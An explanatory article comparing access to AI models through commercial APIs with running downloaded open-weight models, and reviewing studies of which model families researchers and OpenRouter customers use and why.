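# Commercial APIs, open-weight models and the independent scrutiny of AI

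## Two ways to reach a model: a company's API and downloaded weights

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes, piece by piece, what text is likely to follow. Its behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers it learns in training, of which the largest models have trillions. People who did not build a model can reach it in two main ways. They can use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send prompts to a model on a company's computers and get answers back, while the company keeps the weights. Or, if the developer has published the weights, they can download them and run the model themselves.

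A closed model is one that outsiders can reach only through its developer's app or API. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are closed. An open-weight model has weights that anyone with the hardware can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly stricter definition of open-weight, which also requires the developer to supply the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to compute the model's probabilities for any input.

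### One prompt through an API

In February 2026, a user of OpenAI's developer forum described a test that had gone wrong, in a post titled *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. In the test, a model reads search results from 6 February and picks the best next date to schedule something. To make the test repeatable, the user told the model to treat 6 February as today's date. This section uses that prompt as its example.

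To use a company's API, a researcher opens an account, accepts the provider's terms and pays by the token, the word or piece of a word that models read and write. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page that describes that model for API customers, lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and a cap on requests per minute that rises as the customer spends more.

The request has to name a model. GPT, Claude, Qwen and Llama are model families, each covering all the versions that a developer sells or releases under one name. Within a family, the most specific version a customer can request is a snapshot, which is fixed and dated, such as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. Some models have no dated snapshot. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra, for example, only under its undated name. The name "chat-latest" points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records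 four changes to the model behind it between late June and late November 2026.

The provider can then add its own text. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which states how the company's models should behave, OpenAI's system messages outrank the API customer's instructions, which outrank the end user's. OpenAI may insert such messages without the customer knowing. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison reported finding one by asking GPT-5 for the date through the API. The model gave the correct date, and when a system prompt told it to speak French, it gave the correct date in French.

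This spoiled the scheduling test. The forum user tried the instruction about the date on four models. Two Google models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave 6 February. GPT-5 mini gave 12 February, with the explanation that a system message with that date conflicted with the user's instruction and took priority. One informal trial per model is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that it can happen, and that a comparison of these models on scheduling would partly measure how they handle contradictory dates.

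Filters also examine the request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers that can decline a request before the answer begins or partway through it. One category covers help with developing competing AI models, and Anthropic warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. Customers can choose to have declined requests pass automatically to another Claude model. The response names the model that answered, but a researcher who turns this option on and doesn't check that field could unknowingly mix two models' answers in one dataset. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI can also reroute a flagged request to a different model, which then appears in the customer's request logs. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that keeps sending high-risk requests can lose access to the model.

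The model runs on the provider's machines. As it processes the prompt, it computes activations, the intermediate values between input and output. Researchers search these values for the mechanisms behind an answer. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model whose provider gives customers its activations.

Most current models reason through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before answering. Customers pay for this text but can't read it. In a sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning. Customers can request a summary, though sometimes only after OpenAI has verified their organisation's identity. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns a Claude model's raw reasoning either, and a different model writes the summary. So a researcher who quotes a Claude model's "reasoning" from the API is quoting another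 model's paraphrase. OpenAI says it hides the raw reasoning because it may contain content that breaks the company's rules for model behaviour, and because competitors could benefit from it.

Last comes sampling, the step that turns the model's calculations into words. For every token *i* in its vocabulary the model computes a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

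*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *T* is the temperature. When it is near zero, the software almost always picks the top-scoring token; higher values spread the probability more evenly across tokens. A second setting, top_p, limits the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the *p<sub>i</sub>*. A token with an even chance has a log-probability of about −0.69, and one with a 1% chance has about −4.6. In the scheduling test, they would show how close the model came to choosing a different date.

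OpenAI doesn't let customers set temperature or top_p on GPT-6 Astra, and it doesn't return log-probabilities for the model. Researchers can still send the same prompt many times and count the answers, but this is imprecise and expensive. If the model picks a given date half the time, an estimate of that share from a hundred repetitions still has a standard error of five percentage points.

The API returns an answer, a token count, the reason the model stopped and perhaps a summary of its reasoning. The provider can see everything else and change any part of it.

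### The same prompt on the researcher's own machine

Testing an open-weight model starts with downloading its weights, usually from Hugging Face, a site that hosts model files. The tester may also have to accept a licence. On the day the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that its weights take up 1.56 terabytes and that large businesses selling access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory holds about a twentieth of the weights, so few university groups can run K3 themselves. Many other open-weight models are far smaller.

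A researcher who runs downloaded weights controls every token that goes into the model. Models trained for conversation take input formatted with a template that marks where each speaker's turn begins. The template can also insert default text, such as today's date, but the researcher can read and edit the template file, and so can keep the date in the scheduling test at 6 February.

No outside filter screens the prompt unless the researcher installs one. The model may still refuse, because developers train refusals into the weights, but the researcher can study that behaviour or remove it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples. The researcher can also record the activations, or change one midway through the calculation and see whether the answer changes. The chain of thought is readable too. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought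 in gpt-oss*, anyone who runs the company's open-weight gpt-oss models can see their raw reasoning, which its hosted models do not show. At the sampling step, the researcher sets the temperature and can save the probability of every token in the vocabulary.

The developer cannot see or stop a study run on downloaded weights. A user can also keep running an old version even after the developer has found a serious vulnerability in it, which the law professor Chinmayi Sharma raised as a security warning in GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). For someone trying to repeat an experiment two years later, being able to run the old version is the main attraction.

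Michaelov and colleagues point out that even when researchers run a model themselves, hardware, software versions and quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory) can change its output, so a careful study reports them. The weights also do not show what the model was trained on, so a researcher who suspects that the test questions were in the training data cannot check without access to that data.

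Researchers can also use open-weight models that someone else runs. Willison reported that on the day Moonshot published K3, seven providers were already selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter. Researchers who use these providers still go through an API, and the host can see their prompts and choose the settings. But a researcher who distrusts one host can try another, or rent machines and run the model themselves to check. For work on activations, Michaelov and colleagues recommend the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US facility that gives researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models.

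With what is called black-box access, researchers see only a model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as log-probabilities, and white-box access lets them see and change everything inside the model. GPT-6 Astra's API offers close to pure black-box access. Downloading a model's weights gives white-box access, but this does not include the training data.

### From unreleased to fully open

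Developers have options between "closed" and "open", the two ends of the scale that most people talk about. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) set out the scale that later authors build on, using systems announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Only what the developer chooses to announce, if anything | DeepMind's Gopher |
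| Gradual or staged | More of the system over a period of months | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app for entering prompts | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud-based or API | Queries from a program, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All components, including training data and code | BLOOM, GPT-J |

Further down the table, outsiders can audit more and the developer can control less. Solaiman presents this as a trade-off without a correct answer. The second level fits awkwardly because staging is a timetable, while the other five levels are kinds of access. A model can change levels after launch.

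In current usage, a fully open model comes with its weights, training code and training data, or enough information about the data to rebuild it. Michaelov and colleagues give Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as examples. The term "open source" is less reliable, because companies and newspapers often apply it to any model with downloadable weights.

The difference between hosted and API access also matters, though both count as closed here. When GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT users reached it through a router that chose which of several models answered. API customers could use the reasoning model directly, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the safety report released with it. Studies conducted through ChatGPT therefore tested the router as well as the models.

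### How the two routes developed

Until 2019 developers commonly published their language models. That February OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing the risk of malicious use. It released a much smaller version instead, as an experiment in what its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) calls "responsible disclosure". Larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights), on 5 November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, according to Aalto University's *Rise of GPT and open source models*.

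In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model through an API. Solaiman notes that outsiders still worked out the sizes of the models behind the API, using a testing tool from the research collective EleutherAI. GPT-3 also returned probabilities for tokens that the user picked, a feature Michaelov and colleagues have not found in any closed model since GPT-3 and its contemporary Jurassic-1.

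In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. Within about two weeks copies were circulating freely online. Solaiman had warned in February that restricting who may download a model is unreliable, since nobody can monitor what approved users pass on. Meta made the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, generally available that July.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time, and anyone could read its chain of thought. DeepSeek also trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs, a method called distillation, and published them. OpenAI followed on 5 August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) presents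 the models as a way for governments and others to run AI on their own infrastructure and keep sensitive data there.

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but didn't release its weights for download until 27 July. It was then the largest open-weight language model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity so quickly that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported. Once the weights were available, other companies could provide the computing capacity that Moonshot lacked.

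In December 2026 the strongest public models are all closed, and the best open-weight models trail them by some months. A frontier model is one of the most capable models existing at a given time, released or not. The definition includes unreleased models because the leading laboratories hold models stronger than any they have released. Outsiders can't use these models through an API or download their weights.

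### What independent scrutiny means

Developers claim, for example, that a model achieves a certain score on a test or that it will not help build a weapon. Scrutiny of such a claim is independent when someone the developer does not control can both test it and publish the result. A consultant's work is not independent in this sense if the consultant tests a model thoroughly but is not allowed to report a bad result, because only the developer learns what the test found.

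Published weights meet both conditions without anyone's permission, at least for claims about the model itself. They are not enough for claims about a company's product, which also includes filters and hidden prompts that do not come with the weights. Outsiders can do a good deal of testing through an API, as the forum user's four-line experiment shows, but only on the provider's terms and for as long as the provider keeps the account open.

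Outsiders generally need the developer's cooperation to investigate an unreleased model or the inner workings of a closed one. External evaluators, who are people or organizations outside the developer, do this work by testing a model or reviewing the developer's safety claims. Some are embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Their contracts may give the developer a redaction right, which is the right to remove information from the evaluator's report before publication.

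## Measuring which models researchers use, and why they choose them

No registry records which AI models researchers use, so estimates come from the text of published papers or from commercial records such as download counts. Recent estimates of the open-weight share run from 4% to 87%, mostly because people counted different things.

### Separating use from mention

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) provides the most detailed count of which language models researchers use. It covers the full text of 21.3 million articles, up to June 2026, from the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus, a machine-readable collection of papers.

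A model's name in a paper does not show that the researchers used the model. "Solar" usually refers to sunlight, not the language model SOLAR, and a paper may describe GPT-4 in its literature review even though its authors never ran it. Dunivin therefore filtered the papers in stages. A dictionary of 159 name stems, grouped into 98 model families, found possible model names in 339,787 papers. For names with other common meanings, a classifier judged from the surrounding text whether the name referred to the model, and 220,844 papers passed. A second classifier judged whether the paper's authors had run, tested or trained the model, which left 178,531. A final filter for disclosure statements, in which authors typically report that ChatGPT helped with their writing, removed another 11,080 papers. Limiting the rest to January 2023 through June 2026 gave a final sample of 157,446 papers whose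 authors used language models as research tools or studied them.

All three classifiers are versions of SciBERT, a small language model trained on scientific text. To train the first two, Dunivin used labels from a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. He checked its labels against 150 hand-coded passages, then had it label 1,500 passages for each task. SciBERT's labels matched DeepSeek's for 92% of passages on whether the name meant the model, and for 89% on whether the authors had used it. The F1 scores, which balance false alarms against misses and have a maximum of 1, were 0.94 and 0.93. The third classifier, for disclosure statements, was trained on labels taken from section headings. Its accuracy was 98% and its F1 score was 0.96.

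These scores measure agreement with DeepSeek's labels, which are sometimes wrong. DeepSeek's F1 for use was 0.94 on the hand-coded passages, but about three-quarters of those passages were uses, which makes a high score easier to reach. Its error rates imply that it labelled roughly one in seven mere mentions as a use. Under Dunivin's rule, one passage labelled as a use is enough for a paper to count as using a family, so a paper that discusses many models at length has many chances to gain a family by mistake. Papers that use several families average 20 passing mentions each, compared with six in papers that use one, so the figures for single-family papers are more reliable.

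### How the denominator changes the answer

Dunivin has another reason for reporting the two groups separately. A team building a benchmark wants many models in it and can add one without leaving out another. But a team that needs a model to sort interview transcripts will often settle on one, so its paper shows more about what researchers prefer.

Among papers that used models from only one family, GPT's share fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. By then Alibaba's Qwen had risen to 22.0%, while Llama had dropped to 8.6% from a peak of 12.0% in 2025. Google's Gemini had 6.2% and Claude had 4.0%. Open-weight families together reached 44.0%.

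That last figure is one of several that the same data can yield for the same six months:

| What is counted, January–June 2026 | Open-weight | Total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers that use one model family | 7,097 | 16,125 | 44.0% |
| Papers that use several families, at least one of them open-weight | 25,291 | 29,000 | 87.2% |
| Both groups of papers pooled | 32,388 | 45,125 | 71.8% |
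| Family uses within the multi-family papers | about 60,800 | 102,476 | 59.3% |

Most of the 87.2% can be explained by the number of model families in multi-family papers, which averages 3.5, rather than by a strong preference for open weights. If families were chosen at random and each had a 44% chance of being open-weight, three choices would include at least one open-weight family 82% of the time (1 − 0.56³), and four would 90% of the time. Researchers whose preference for open weights was no stronger than the single-family group's would therefore still produce a figure close to 87%.

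Counting family uses removes this effect, because a paper that tests GPT, Claude and Llama then contributes one open-weight use out of three. On this count, multi-family papers still lean further towards open weights than single-family papers do, but by 15 percentage points instead of 43. However, the count ignores how much a paper uses each model. If researchers run GPT on a million prompts and Llama on ten, their paper contributes one use of each.

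The pooled 71.8% is the least informative of the four because it changes with the mix of papers. Single-family papers made up 55.1% of the sample in 2023 and 35.7% in 2026. With the 2023 mix, the 2026 rates for the two kinds of paper would have pooled to about 63%. The pooled share can therefore rise just because a larger share of papers compare models.

The relevant figure for what researchers pick when they pick one model is 44.0%. It describes the model family, not how the researcher accessed it, so a researcher who pays a hosting company for access to Qwen counts as an open-weight user in these data, just like one who downloads the weights.

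### The part that Chinese institutions play

Qwen alone accounts for half of the open-weight choices in single-family papers, and Chinese families together for about 60%. Dunivin therefore asked whether researchers in China were driving the increase. The analysis covers the 48,129 single-family papers for which the country of the first or last author's institution was available. It uses logistic regression, which estimates how each factor shifts the odds of an outcome, here the choice of an open-weight family, and adjusts for publication date and research subfield.

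Papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model, compared with papers that had no observed link to China. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, *p* / (1 − *p*), so 2.23 times the odds does not mean 2.23 times the probability, and the difference in probability depends on the starting point. If 30% of papers without a China link in a given subfield and at a given date use open weights, their odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 2.23 gives odds of 0.96 for papers with a Chinese affiliation, which is a probability of 0.96 / 1.96, or 49%. With the same odds ratio, a starting point of 10% corresponds to only 20%, and 60% corresponds to 77%.

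Adjusting for subfield lowers the odds ratio for Chinese institutions from 2.87 to 2.13, so part of the raw difference arises because researchers in China publish more in fields where open weights are common. The 2.23 figure comes from a third version of the model, which also separates out papers by authors with Chinese names who work elsewhere. Those papers had odds 1.23 times as high as papers without a China link.

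Dunivin also split the overall increase between groups. In the regression sample, open-weight use rose from 12.8% in 2023 to 35.8% in 2026, or 23.1 points before rounding. Each group's contribution has two parts:

contribution = (average share of the sample × change in open-weight rate) + (average open-weight rate × change in share of the sample)

For Chinese institutions, the first part is +12.1 points and the second is −1.9. Together they account for 10.2 points, or 44.0% of the increase, although these institutions produced only 24.8% of the sample in 2026. (The open-weight share of single-family papers is also 44.0%, by coincidence.) Papers with no observed China link contributed 9.2 points, so the increase was far from confined to China.

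Missing data weaken the split more than they weaken the odds ratio. The author database Dunivin used listed a country for only 39.5% of Qwen papers from 2026, which helps explain why the open-weight share in this sample is 35.8% rather than 44.0%. The negative second part may also come from these gaps, since papers by authors with Chinese names were less likely than others to have country data in 2026.

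A further model separates Chinese open-weight families from the rest. After adjustment for field and date, the estimated choices in 2026 were:

| Papers | Chinese open-weight | Other open-weight | Closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| No observed China link | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

Dunivin concludes that openness itself is not what attracts Chinese institutions, because they would then choose Llama or Mistral more often than others do, and they don't. This argument is weaker than it looks, because in a single-family paper, a researcher who picks Qwen cannot also pick Llama. Someone who wants open weights above all and considers Qwen the best of them would never appear in the table's middle column. Relative to closed models, Chinese institutions chose other open-weight families slightly more often (15.0% to 47.9%, against 18.5% to 72.3% for papers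 without a link to China). The table does show that closed models remain the usual choice in single-family papers without a link to China, at more than seven in ten.

### Why another count finds 78%

*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 78% of the foundation models scientists have adopted since 2019 are open. Foundation models are large pretrained models that people can adapt to many tasks. They include language models and models that recognise objects in images or predict the shapes of proteins.

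The team listed 1,629 foundation models released by 2024 and found 522,248 papers that cite them. They used GPT-4.1-mini to classify each citation, based on three sentences of context, by whether the citing paper only mentioned the model, used it as it was, or trained it further. They counted the last two as adoption. Treating every citation as a use would have overstated adoption by 160% over the five years before the study.

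Trišović and colleagues also corrected for the greater chance of labelling errors in longer papers. GPT-4.1-mini wrongly labelled 4.6% of background citations as adoption. If such errors were independent, a paper with ten background citations would have a 38% chance of at least one mislabelled citation. The team estimated how often this happened for papers of different lengths and lowered their totals accordingly.

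The gap between 78% and 44% is explained by several differences in what the two studies measure. Vision models make up 62% of the use that Trišović and colleagues recorded, and language models 25%. The models that scientists adopt most include ResNet-152 and VGG16, which classify images, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures and accounts for 56% of adoptions in chemistry. Researchers can download all three. Even among language models, the most used is often BERT, an open model from 2018 that represents text but does not generate it. Dunivin counted only generative language models, which excludes BERT, and over half of the single-family papers in that study are in computer science.

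Timing cannot explain the gap, although the periods also differ (2019 to 2024 against 2026). In 2023, which both studies cover, the open-weight share in Dunivin's regression sample was only 12.8%. Looking at an earlier period widens the gap, so the kinds of model must explain most of it.

Counting citations probably also tilts the result towards open models, because some companies announce models in blog posts and publish no paper. A citation count may miss researchers who name such a model in their methods section without citing a paper, but Dunivin's search for names in the text would find the model.

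The two studies also seem to show opposite trends. Trišović and colleagues found that use of closed models grew by 423% a year from 2020 through 2023, against 24% for open models. Over three years, that multiplies closed use by about 143 and open use by about 1.9. Closed use must have started very low to grow that much, and open models still dominated the total afterwards. Much of the increase came from language models with more than 100 billion parameters. Together, the studies suggest that closed language models spread through science very quickly up to 2023, and that open-weight language models then regained some of the share they had lost.

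Trišović and colleagues also found that the models scientists adopt have become smaller relative to the models developers build. In 2015 the average adopted model was 5.4 times as large as the average model built that year. By 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average adopted one. Nearly three-quarters of the models adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, while about three-quarters of those built had a billion or more. The team suspects that cost and technical difficulty explain the gap, and notes that papers using larger models appear in higher-impact journals and collect more citations. That correlation is no reason to pick a larger model, because well-funded groups may have both better hardware and better access to journals. Part of the gap also reflects what the models are for, since a biologist who counts cells in microscope images doesn't need a trillion-parameter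 language model.

### What tokens, dollars and downloads count

Market figures are more up to date than papers, and people often quote them as evidence of what "users" prefer. The most common source is OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers both closed and open-weight models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens, found that open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Its authors work at OpenRouter and at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenRouter.

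Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, analysed OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. Open models handled 21% of tokens but brought in 4% of revenue, because they cost about a sixth as much per token. By June 2026 their token share had more than tripled, to 69.1% of the volume that OpenRouter's rankings attribute to named models, according to the investor Tunguz. Their share of spending rose by far fewer percentage points. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which uses OpenRouter data up to April 2026, puts it at about 15%, roughly a third of their share of tokens.

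| Measure | Period | Open-weight share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers that use one language-model family | January–June 2026 | 44% | Dunivin |
| Adoptions of foundation models of all kinds | 2019–2024 | 78% | Trišović and colleagues |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | May–September 2025 | 21% | Nagle and Yue |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | late 2025 | about 33% | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | June 2026 | 69% | Tunguz |
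| Revenue on OpenRouter | May–September 2025 | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| Spending on OpenRouter | to April 2026 | about 15% | *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* |

Tokens are a poor measure of work done, because models differ in how much text they produce for the same task. In *OckBench* (2025), a test of how efficiently models reason, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on its highest setting scored 82.5% and used 83,600 tokens, while GPT-5.4 on a medium setting scored 82.0% with 3,200. If customers split their problems evenly between the two, DeepSeek's open-weight model would account for 96% of the output tokens. OpenRouter's totals also include input tokens, which reduces the effect. Free offers also distort the totals. Dataconomy reported that giveaways by Cline and other developer tools had affected the token volume of the open-weight model MiniMax M2.5.

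OpenRouter also handles only a small part of the market, just under 1% of paid language-model use by Nagle and Yue's estimate. Large customers of OpenAI or Anthropic tend to buy directly, and people who run models on their own machines don't appear in its data at all. Mozilla wrote, when announcing its report on open-source AI in 2026, that open models power roughly a third of "real-world AI usage", but according to Carey in *Mozilla Report*, the report's usage data came from OpenRouter. Researchers are an unknown fraction of OpenRouter's customers, and programming accounts for more than half of its tokens.

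Downloads capture some of what OpenRouter misses. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, Qwen models had 942 million downloads and Llama models had 476 million. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the total. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records with duplicates removed, which makes the count more precise but still doesn't show whether anyone ran the model. Because closed models have no downloads, these figures can rank open models against each other but can't show what share of use is open-weight.

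For research, that ranking may be more useful than OpenRouter's. In the year to November 2025, DeepSeek models handled 14.4 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, against 5.6 trillion for Qwen. But Qwen is far ahead on Hugging Face, and it leads DeepSeek by 22.0% to 3.0% in Dunivin's single-family papers. Qwen comes in many small sizes that a university group can run and fine-tune, which would explain why it does well in both places. The difference between commercial traffic and research use is even clearer for Llama. Lambert and Brand found that by January 2026 Meta had dropped off OpenRouter's monthly list of the ten most-used open models, yet Llama still appears in 41.3% of the multi-family papers from 2026. Some of that difference is due to publication delay, since a paper from early 2026 may report experiments from 2025.

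### Do APIs steer researchers towards closed models?

A common complaint is that researchers drift towards closed models because they are easier to set up, even in studies that open weights would serve better. A researcher can start using a closed model within minutes of opening an account, while an open-weight model may need hardware and someone who can set it up. GPT's 80.9% share in 2023 and the rapid growth in closed-model use before then both fit this account.

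Access explains the later changes less well. OpenAI's API was still available in 2026, but GPT's share of single-family papers had nearly halved. Llama lost share to Qwen over the last year of that period even though researchers can download both, so something other than how researchers access the models must have driven that change.

The complaint also conflates "closed" with "API", although hosting companies sell API access to open-weight models too. Neither Dunivin nor Trišović and colleagues recorded how researchers accessed the models they used, which a direct test would require. Without that information, we can only examine how well other explanations account for the same pattern.

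In both studies, the researchers themselves mixed open and closed models according to the task. Dunivin used DeepSeek to label passages, SciBERT to process the full collection, and OpenAI's Codex to help write the code. Trišović and colleagues tried several ways of classifying citations, including open models, and found that GPT-4.1-mini gave the best results. For the simpler job of extracting authors' affiliations, they ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on their institution's computers. They also acknowledge research credits from OpenAI.

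**Early lead.** GPT was the model family most researchers knew when ChatGPT made language models popular, and Dunivin attributes its dominance in 2023 to this head start. Such a lead can persist after other models become well known, because later researchers reuse earlier code and want results they can compare with published ones. Among commercial users, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* finds that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month of its data, although switching there takes little more than changing a name in the code. The other developers may have stayed with one model out of inertia, or they may have tested the alternatives and been satisfied with their choice.

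Price alone explains little about which models customers choose. Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and benchmark scores. In one example, a Qwen model beat GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests at less than a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 had far more traffic. They estimate that customers across the market could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching whenever an open model was cheaper and better on benchmarks.

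That estimate assumes that OpenRouter's customers resemble other customers and that benchmarks capture what customers care about. Nagle, who is also affiliated with the Linux Foundation, and Yue say they don't know why customers stay. They list ten possible explanations, including switching costs, security concerns, trust in established brands and not knowing about alternatives. OpenRouter's customers can switch without a new account or contract, so any switching costs must come from something else, such as having prompts tuned to one model. A research group halfway through a study has an even stronger reason to stay, since changing models would break the comparison with its earlier results.

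Aubakirova and colleagues likewise found only a weak link between price and use. A 10% lower price was associated with 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This comparison across models does not show how use would change if one model became cheaper, because whatever makes people want a model often also makes it expensive.

**Capability.** Closed models still lead on the hardest tasks. Carey reports that GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of long command-line tasks, against 67.9% for the best open model. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that public tests may understate the lead of recent frontier models. This lead may settle the choice for a study of what the best AI agents can do, but it matters much less for the routine labelling that many applied papers need. DeepSeek, for example, achieved an F1 of 0.97 in deciding whether a name referred to a model, which left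 little room for a closed model to do better.

Of the possible explanations, the size figures best support hardware limits. Scientists mostly adopt models with under a billion parameters, which run on modest equipment, while much of the growth in closed-model use came from models above 100 billion, which few universities can run. An API lets a group without such equipment use a large model for studies it could not otherwise have done. This effect differs from the complaint that APIs draw researchers away from open models they would have used. Use of open models kept growing while closed-model use rose sharply, which suggests that at least some of the closed use was additional. Hosted open-weight models now also spare researchers the hardware costs.

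**Language and location.** The strong link between Chinese institutions and Chinese models could arise because Qwen handles Chinese well, because colleagues already use it, or because American providers don't serve customers in China, which would be a matter of access rather than preference. Authors with Chinese names at institutions outside China offer a partial check, since they face fewer barriers to American APIs. Their estimated use of Chinese open-weight families in 2026 was 15.4%, above the 9.2% for papers without a China link but far below the 37.1% for Chinese institutions. Working at an institution in China therefore seems to matter more than language or personal networks, though Dunivin stresses that names are a crude indicator of both.

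A company that gives researchers free API credits lowers the price of only its own models. Trišović and colleagues, who study model choice, acknowledge receiving such credits. The acknowledgement doesn't show that the credits changed which model they picked, and the team says it compared several options. Researchers could measure the effect by searching acknowledgement sections for credits and comparing the models used in those papers with the ones the same authors used before.

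**Reviewers.** Authors often include GPT because they expect a reviewer to ask for it. GPT appears in 64.6% of multi-family papers from 2026, and Dunivin suggests that it serves as the standard closed model for comparison. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main computational linguistics conferences, has told reviewers that asking for a comparison with a closed model is reasonable only if it bears directly on the paper's claim. The rule suggests that reviewers were asking too freely. Their demands could inflate the GPT figure for multi-family papers, but they explain less about single-family papers, because adding a GPT baseline would usually have made the paper multi-family. By 2026 authors may feel the same pressure to include Qwen, which appears in 62.1% of multi-family papers.

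The evidence best supports hardware and capability as explanations for choices involving large models and difficult tasks, and location as an explanation for the rise of Qwen. It remains plausible that APIs generally drew researchers towards closed models in 2023, when few open-weight language models were competitive, but researchers would have made the same choices if they had simply wanted the best model available.

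### Price changes, outages and retirements as experiments

All of the evidence above is observational. Researchers who chose closed models differ from those who chose open ones in budget, field, country and the question they wanted to answer, and adjusting for field and date removes only some of these differences. Learning about causes requires a natural experiment, an event that changes some researchers' options for reasons unrelated to their preferences.

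*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) applies the idea to a different subject, treating OpenAI's price cuts and releases of cheaper models in 2023 and 2024 as sudden changes in the supply of AI text. A study of researchers' choices could use the same dates, but price cuts on unchanged models would isolate the effect of price better than releases of new models. GPT-4o mini, for example, was both cheaper and better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, scoring 82% against 69.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. An increase in use after its release could therefore come from the price or the quality.

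A model's retirement would provide better evidence of what keeps researchers from switching, because it forces a choice on people who would otherwise have stayed with the same model. The standard method, difference in differences, tracks research groups that relied on the retired model and similar groups whose closed model stayed on sale, then subtracts the change in the second set from the change in the first. Suppose open-weight use rises from 20% to 35% among the groups that lost their model and from 20% to 28% among the others. The retirement then accounts for 7 of the 15 points. This holds only if both sets of groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace, and comparing their earlier trends is a partial check. It would also help to record which models the affected groups moved to. If nearly all of them chose the same company's next model, that would suggest that habit, existing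 code or credits kept them there.

Outages last hours or days, so their effects don't appear in published papers. The logs of a platform such as OpenRouter would show which model customers switched to during an outage and whether they came back afterwards. Customers who return at once presumably prefer the original model, while those who stay with the substitute were probably using the original out of habit, since the outage didn't change either model's price or quality.

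None of these events isolates the effect of API access, because each changes a model's price or availability. A test of that effect would keep the model the same and change only how researchers can access it. Kimi K3 came close, but the eleven days between its launch and the release of its weights were too short for research habits to form. A much better test would be for a developer to release the weights of an established API model after a year or two. If researchers kept using the API for work they could now do on their own machines, convenience would be the likely reason. To detect this, someone would have to record how researchers accessed the model in each study, which they could report in one sentence of their methods section.

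## Choosing a model that can support the study's claim

Researchers should choose a model based on the claim they want to make. To report that a model solved a certain problem, they need one solution that others can check. Claiming that models solve such problems because of how developers train them requires a model that stays the same, access to its inner workings, and knowledge of its training.

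Michaelov and colleagues set out which claims each kind of model can support. They consider claims that should still hold the next time someone runs the model, and leave aside studies that only describe one run. They argue that closed models create three problems for such claims: versioning, credit assignment and information restriction.

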